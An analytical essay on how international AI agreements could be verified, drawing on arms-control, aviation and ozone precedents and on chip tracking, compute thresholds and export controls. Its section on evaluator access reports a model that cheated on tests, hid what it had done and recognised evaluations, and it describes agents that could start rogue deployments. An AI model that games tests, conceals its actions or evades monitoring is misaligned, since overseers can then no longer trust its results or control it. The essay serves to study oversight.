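In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government did not believe them, but some respected American scientists found the story plausible, and without inspectors nobody could settle the matter. The best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, but the Soviet Union was never penalised for it.

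Insiders were the most useful source of information in this case, as they have sometimes been about AI labs. That is a good argument for the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, though the defection came ten years after the accident.

Countries negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would probably miss cheating and would expose companies' trade secrets and its own defensive research. AI labs and their governments could raise both objections to inspections of the labs. Compliance and verification are back on the agenda, in a working group that treaty members set up in 2022, according to CBW Events (2026). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the group's tenth session for 7–11 December 2026.

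Like the convention, the White House Accord has no agreed penalty for breaking it, though it does promise audits.

### Aviation and access to the American market

Almost every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded in the 1940s. Its members agree on safety standards, write them into their own laws and supervise their own airlines. Since 1999 ICAO has audited every member's regulator, and it publishes the results. It also issues public warnings about the most serious problems, but it cannot ground an airline.

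The United States can bar foreign airlines from its airports. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA began checking foreign regulators. It examines a country's laws, its regulator's staff and how its inspectors deal with problems, then puts the country in one of two categories. Airlines from a country in the lower one, Category 2, can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those flights as their own.

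The FAA rated Mexico Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 because of problems with the Mexican regulator, not the safety of any one airline. Mexican airlines still lost business to American competitors, which gave them a strong reason to press their government for reform. Mexico changed its aviation law and improved its inspections before the FAA restored its rating. India regained its rating in just over a year, while Thailand took more than nine years.

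Aviation safety oversight is the closest precedent for Altman's forum, because a country's companies lose access when its government fails to meet a common standard. The threat of losing access clearly gets governments to act. It is harder to say how many crashes this has prevented, since better aircraft and training made flying safer in the same decades.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to keeping foreign products out of the country. An airliner has to land at an American airport, where officials can turn it away, but people can download a foreign AI model from almost anywhere.

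It is also unclear who would put the United States in Category 2. Aviation regulators abroad grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, so authorities in other large markets can act against an American product. But their airlines could fly other aircraft, and the leading American AI models have fewer substitutes.

### The Montreal Protocol and the return of CFC-11

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each country reports how much it makes, imports and exports. Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade limits a major reason almost every country joined. Rich members also pay poorer ones to switch to other chemicals.

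The Montreal Protocol required members to consider trade restrictions on goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 members decided that this was not feasible, so the restrictions never took effect. The import rule in Trager and colleagues' certification plan would also restrict goods based on how they were made, and could fail for the same reason.

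By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, probably because someone was making the gas again.

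The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to two provinces. The Chinese government cracked down on the factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

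No inspector visited a factory on the treaty's behalf, and China faced no trade penalty. Scientists discovered the violation because CFC-11 mixes into the shared atmosphere, where they could measure it without China's permission. Even then, discovering it took about six years. China also had little to lose by stopping, since the illegal gas only saved some small firms money and safer substitutes were already on sale. Neither would be true of a lab secretly training a much better model.

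### What an AI inspector could count

An AI treaty could try to control the chips that train models, the weights that training produces, or the algorithms that researchers use. These differ greatly in how easily someone can hide or copy them.

| What the treaty controls | How hard it is to make | Can people copy it? | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium for weapons | Very hard; needs large plants | No | Radiation, and particles in dust |
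| Pathogens | Fairly easy to grow, harder to turn into weapons | Yes, from a tiny sample | Outbreaks and defectors |
| Airliners | Very hard | No | They have to land at airports |
| CFCs | Easy for a chemical plant | No | The gas in the atmosphere |
| Advanced AI chips | Very hard; few factories can do it | No | Sales records, and the power and heat of large data centres |
| Model weights | Very expensive to train | Yes, perfectly, within hours | Very little until someone uses them |
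| Algorithms | Need skilled researchers | Yes, even from memory | Very little |

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Very few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier training run needs many thousands of them in one place or a few linked places. An inspectorate could keep accounts of chips as the IAEA does of uranium, and would have the same difficulty confirming that none had been left undeclared. It would also have to know how the chips were being used. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, but a data centre could switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within hours.

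Weights are more like pathogens. A spy who copies them leaves the original in place, so counting the stock would not reveal the theft.

Better algorithms weaken controls on chips just as they weaken compute thresholds. Nuclear inspectors have faced a milder version of this problem. Rosenthal and colleagues note that as enrichment became cheaper and easier to obtain, the technical basis for some choices behind the 1970s safeguards became less sound.

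### Whether AI needs an IAEA

Scholars who defend the nuclear comparison mostly base their argument on chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed how verification worked under three types of nuclear agreement. It concluded that checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as the problems nuclear inspectors have already dealt with. But this would take substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop secure ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments would need to start an incomplete inspection system early so they could quickly fill its gaps in a crisis.

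Simon Chesterman defends the comparison on political grounds. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), he proposed an agency based on the bargain behind the IAEA, under which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar offer on AI might address Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, if the benefits were real.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach. They argue that governments cannot keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building AI with a given level of ability keeps falling. They say that trying would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They would rather make society resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit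 them.

Their argument is strong for abilities that the best models had a year or two ago, which open models soon match. It is weaker for the frontier, where only about five labs compete and each new model still needs enormous numbers of chips. An inspectorate might slow the arrival of the most capable systems and give defenders time to prepare, though it could not stop AI from spreading. Resilience would also do little against a model that its developer could not control.

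Both sides can learn from the United States' 1946 proposal, made before the IAEA existed, for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about powerful technologies and found that radical plans for international control can attract broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". The many endorsements of a conditional pause in 2026 deserve the same caution.

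Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" rarely mention that the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, do not have to accept full IAEA safeguards. An AI agency on the same lines would inspect countries without frontier labs and exempt the United States and China, which have most of those labs.

The better nuclear precedent for the United States and China is probably the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles. Each side let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors watched the gates and checked anything large enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not learn how the factory worked. The arrangement lasted because each government wanted to know what the other was building. Washington and Beijing would need a similar checkpoint, where inspectors could check what a data centre was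 doing without seeing the model inside.

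## What outsiders can detect: model testing and compute monitoring

For now, outsiders learn about frontier AI mostly by testing the models that labs agree to show them. These tests can reveal what a model can do, but not whether the lab has a stronger one it hasn't disclosed. Detecting one would require monitoring the chips and electricity used for training, but no inspector can yet check what an AI data centre is doing without seeing the model inside.

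### What evaluators learn from different kinds of access

The simplest way to test a model is through an API, which lets a program send it requests over the internet, much as a paying customer would. If the model breaks into a test computer, the evaluator knows that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more attempts or fewer safeguards.

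OpenAI gave its evaluators more than this in June 2026, before the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, could read the model's raw reasoning, and got updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal work. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies. METR caught it cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

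| Attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI and benchmark scores OpenAI supplied, that the model could not fully automate AI research. So even with fairly deep access, METR had to rely on the company's numbers for its most important finding.

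Access to the model's reasoning and to OpenAI's incident reports was more useful for studying misbehaviour. METR learned that the model sometimes concealed what it had done, but was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and says that no ordinary pre-release test could determine whether it had. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, found that that model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and still misbehave in ordinary use.

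To learn how a lab uses AI internally, an evaluator has to look beyond the models it sells. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

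That exercise covered development as well as release, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

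METR examined Anthropic in more depth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that its team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and studied staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR could not have estimated the speedup by testing finished models. The estimate is still very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

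Most of METR's work before a release is quite different. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. FINRA's examiners similarly relied on information from firms when they missed Madoff's fraud. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's figures were wrong, but METR's few tests could check only a small part of them.

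The companies also have some say over what METR publishes about a new model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR had to agree to the final text. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the GPT-5.6 report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misaligned AI than tests of a single model at its release. That seems right for any danger that begins inside the lab. Tests before release are still useful for judging what criminals could do with a model, since criminals will have about the same access as the testers.

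### Why tests wear out

A test is only informative if some models fail it. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. It also made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, a problem testers call saturation.

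Harder tests take longer to build. To know that a task would take an expert a month, test developers have to pay experts to try it or make an educated guess. Each new model then makes part of that work obsolete. Hassabis proposes that a standards body update its tests every quarter, but it would have to keep up with labs that also improve their models every quarter and have far more money.

Testers must also keep their questions secret. If a question and its answer appear online, a later model may be trained on them, and its score will then partly measure memory. Even careful testers find secrecy difficult, because questions sent through an API pass through the lab's servers. They have to trust the lab not to keep the questions, or run the model on computers the lab does not control.

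Secret tests have drawbacks too. Outside scientists cannot check whether the questions are good, and a lab that fails will want to know why. Testers could publish old questions after replacing them, which would let critics judge the quality of the tests without helping anyone pass the next one.

### Testing time against a 30-day window

Evaluators usually get much less than a month. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect testing times from companies' and evaluators' documents, then spot-checked the results. The first seven rows below come from that list, and the last two come from METR.

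| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
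| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The list covers only models with a published time, so the typical period could be longer or shorter. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice, which describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks. Hassabis's window of "up to 30 days" would be a big improvement on current practice, but even the full 30 calendar days contain only about 21 working days, close to the EU's minimum.

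Short deadlines limit what evaluators can test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. In its ten days with Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks on the model's usefulness for AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment or check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR did say that earlier models might have crossed one, but only after it had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data.

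A late report can also be out of date. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but published them on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. By then METR had finished its longer study inside the company and was referring readers to that instead.

An evaluator also needs permission to test. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but like CAISI it cannot demand access. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and it withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). When Kelly reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold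 their new models from Britain, the companies had appeared to be making that choice themselves. A foreign testing institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the labs.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Training a frontier model takes enough hardware for an outsider to notice. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is enough for a model with 500 billion parameters. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the run would need about 9,600 chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 13.5 megawatts, roughly the average use of 11,000 American homes.

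A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 320,000 of the same chips and 450 megawatts of power, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, but a run of that size would still need an enormous site. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

Photographs cannot show what the chips are doing, and engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, each of which would attract less attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

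### Methods for monitoring compute, and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. The paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers computing work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

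| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cloud companies | Who is using large amounts of compute, if the reports are honest | Partly in use; the EU requires developers to report large training runs |
| Site inspections | How many chips a data centre holds, and whether any leave | Could start at once, but no treaty provides for them |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
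| Compute accounting | How much of a data centre's time went on declared work | Proposed; needs a computer centre that both sides trust |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared work | Proposed; needs engineering and tests against attack |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work matches the computing done | Proposed; needs sensors and better models of normal use |
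| Secure processing on the chip | Which model a tester examined, without revealing its weights | Early versions exist, but may not withstand a powerful state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Hidden projects and false declarations | Could start with little preparation |

Cloud companies are a natural source of reports because their billing records can show, for example, which customer rented 10,000 chips for three months. But the biggest labs increasingly have their own data centres, and Google is both a cloud company and a frontier lab, so a government would have to require reports from whoever operates the chips.

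Outsiders can check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip answers signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far it can be from that server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so the method fails if somebody extracts the key. Even when the method works, it shows where the chip is but not who is using it.

Inspectors could learn more from compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of its work and proves that it had no time left for anything forbidden. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and inspectors can confirm 95% of what it did. The other 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP at that site but more than the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to confirm about 97% of the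 site's work. They would also need to add up the unexplained time at all the country's other data centres.

Inspectors might confirm an entry in the register by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. The country would have to let them use its code and data, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both governments trust, though they call such a place "a tall order". A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the site but would not need to see any code.

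Baker and colleagues combine the methods into six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a secret training run, there would be a 66% chance that at least one caught it. For a violation worth $10 billion, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from more than $33 billion with one method to about $15 billion with all three. The benefit would be smaller if the methods tended to fail together, for example because one government had frightened both its engineers and its whistleblowers into silence.

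Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices did not exist yet and nobody had tested them against a hostile government.

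Scher and Thiergart of MIRI reach a similar view. They think countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but that the vast majority of the methods need years of research first. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one device for checking a chip's work in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Until the technology is ready, Scher and Thiergart would rely on more access instead, such as letting inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. This is technically easy but requires more trust between governments, and the countries that most need an agreement may be the least willing to let each other's inspectors in.

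### Export controls and smuggled chips

The United States has been trying to keep its best AI chips out of China since October 2022, and these export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers don't report their sales. Even the lowest estimate is about the number of H100s needed for the run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the smuggled chips varied in type and went to many buyers.

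Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is fairly strong evidence that smuggling happens, since Nvidia had every reason to play it down, but it does not show how many chips are smuggled. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and did not get a clear answer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

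Megaspeed's history suggests why sales records were not enough. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers did not need an export licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

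Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Huang (2026) says in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew or how many chips moved. Whatever they find, inspectors cannot rely on a manufacturer's records to learn who has a chip now, because those records show only who first bought it.

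Nvidia has introduced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect chip smuggling. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and wants government and industry to share information. Location checks would also help, because they could show that a computer meant for Singapore is in China. But they would not detect a Chinese lab using chips remotely in another country. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said there were reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

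On 16 November the administration issued a rule to deal with both problems. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to those three countries, as well as to Indonesia and Brazil, and the rule forbids China to rent large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy. To comply, cloud companies will have to find out who their customers really are. Megaspeed's case suggests this will be difficult.

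A treaty might do better than export controls, because China has never agreed to those controls and does not let American inspectors look for smuggled chips. Members of a treaty could declare their chips and open their data centres. But at the start, an unknown number of chips would already be in unknown places. The count would become more accurate over the years as old chips wore out or became uneconomic, though perhaps too slowly if countries wanted an agreement immediately.

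### How a compute threshold loses its grip

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed compute threshold starts to miss capable models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take a third of that in one year and a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in two. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover today's model but miss an equally capable one trained two years later, though both could do the same harm.

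In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is 2.8 times a year, close to the threefold figure. Their uncertainty was large, from 5 to 14 months, and makes a big difference after two years:

| Time for the required compute to halve | Fall per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
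|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 980 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 400 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 115 |

The original run would have needed about 3,200 H100s. So the model falls below the legal threshold, and the computers that train it become much easier to hide, because a few hundred chips would fit in an ordinary building and use less electricity than many factories. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips, so by then even perfect versions might not apply.

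Ho and colleagues based their estimate on models from 2012 to 2023, before AI did much of the research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the previous pace is a reason to expect the old estimate to be too low, although it is not a measure of training efficiency. If the required compute halved every four months, reaching the same ability after two years would take 1/64 as much compute, or about 50 chips.

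Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that no single measure is perfect but considers FLOP thresholds relatively straightforward. A yearly reduction would also be easy to write into law. But each reduction would cover more developers, including university groups and small companies, and give inspectors more sites to visit. Regulators could combine the threshold with benchmarks to exempt weaker models, but only after those models have been trained.

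A fixed compute threshold still covers the leading labs' newest models, because those labs keep increasing the size of their largest training runs. It can therefore give inspectors some warning of new dangers. However, it cannot keep a dangerous ability rare once smaller developers can reproduce it with less compute than the threshold. Scher and Thiergart also expect that agreements may have to cover the later stages of training and the compute a model uses once it is in service, which a limit on the first stage would miss.

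### What open-weight models do to a gate on release

Open-weight models make the same problem arrive sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Hassabis expected open models to have today's hacking abilities within 18 months. That estimate may be too long, though the gap could be different for the strongest closed models or for biology.

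If a regulator kept a closed model off the market because it was too good at hacking, and a foreign lab published the weights of an equally good one six months later, criminals would get the ability anyway. The delay would still be valuable if software makers used those months to fix the flaws the first model had found, as Anthropic intended when it limited access to Mythos Preview. A restriction that delays access therefore needs a plan for how defenders will use the time.

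Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to correct. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 for every customer by adding a filter on its servers. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using the old copy or retrained it to remove the safeguards. Pre-release testers therefore have to assume that users will have an open-weight model without safeguards, and should judge it in that condition.

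Openness helps evaluators by letting them test a model without the company's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out this way, so nobody could set a deadline, edit the report or withdraw access. The tests came after the models were released, though, when a bad result could warn people but no longer stop them from downloading the model.

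A government can block an open-weight release but not reverse it, so officials need early warning. Compute monitoring could at least reveal that a large training run was under way, whether or not the lab planned to release the weights. Officials would then need the lab's cooperation, or a legal right to enter, to find out what the model could do.
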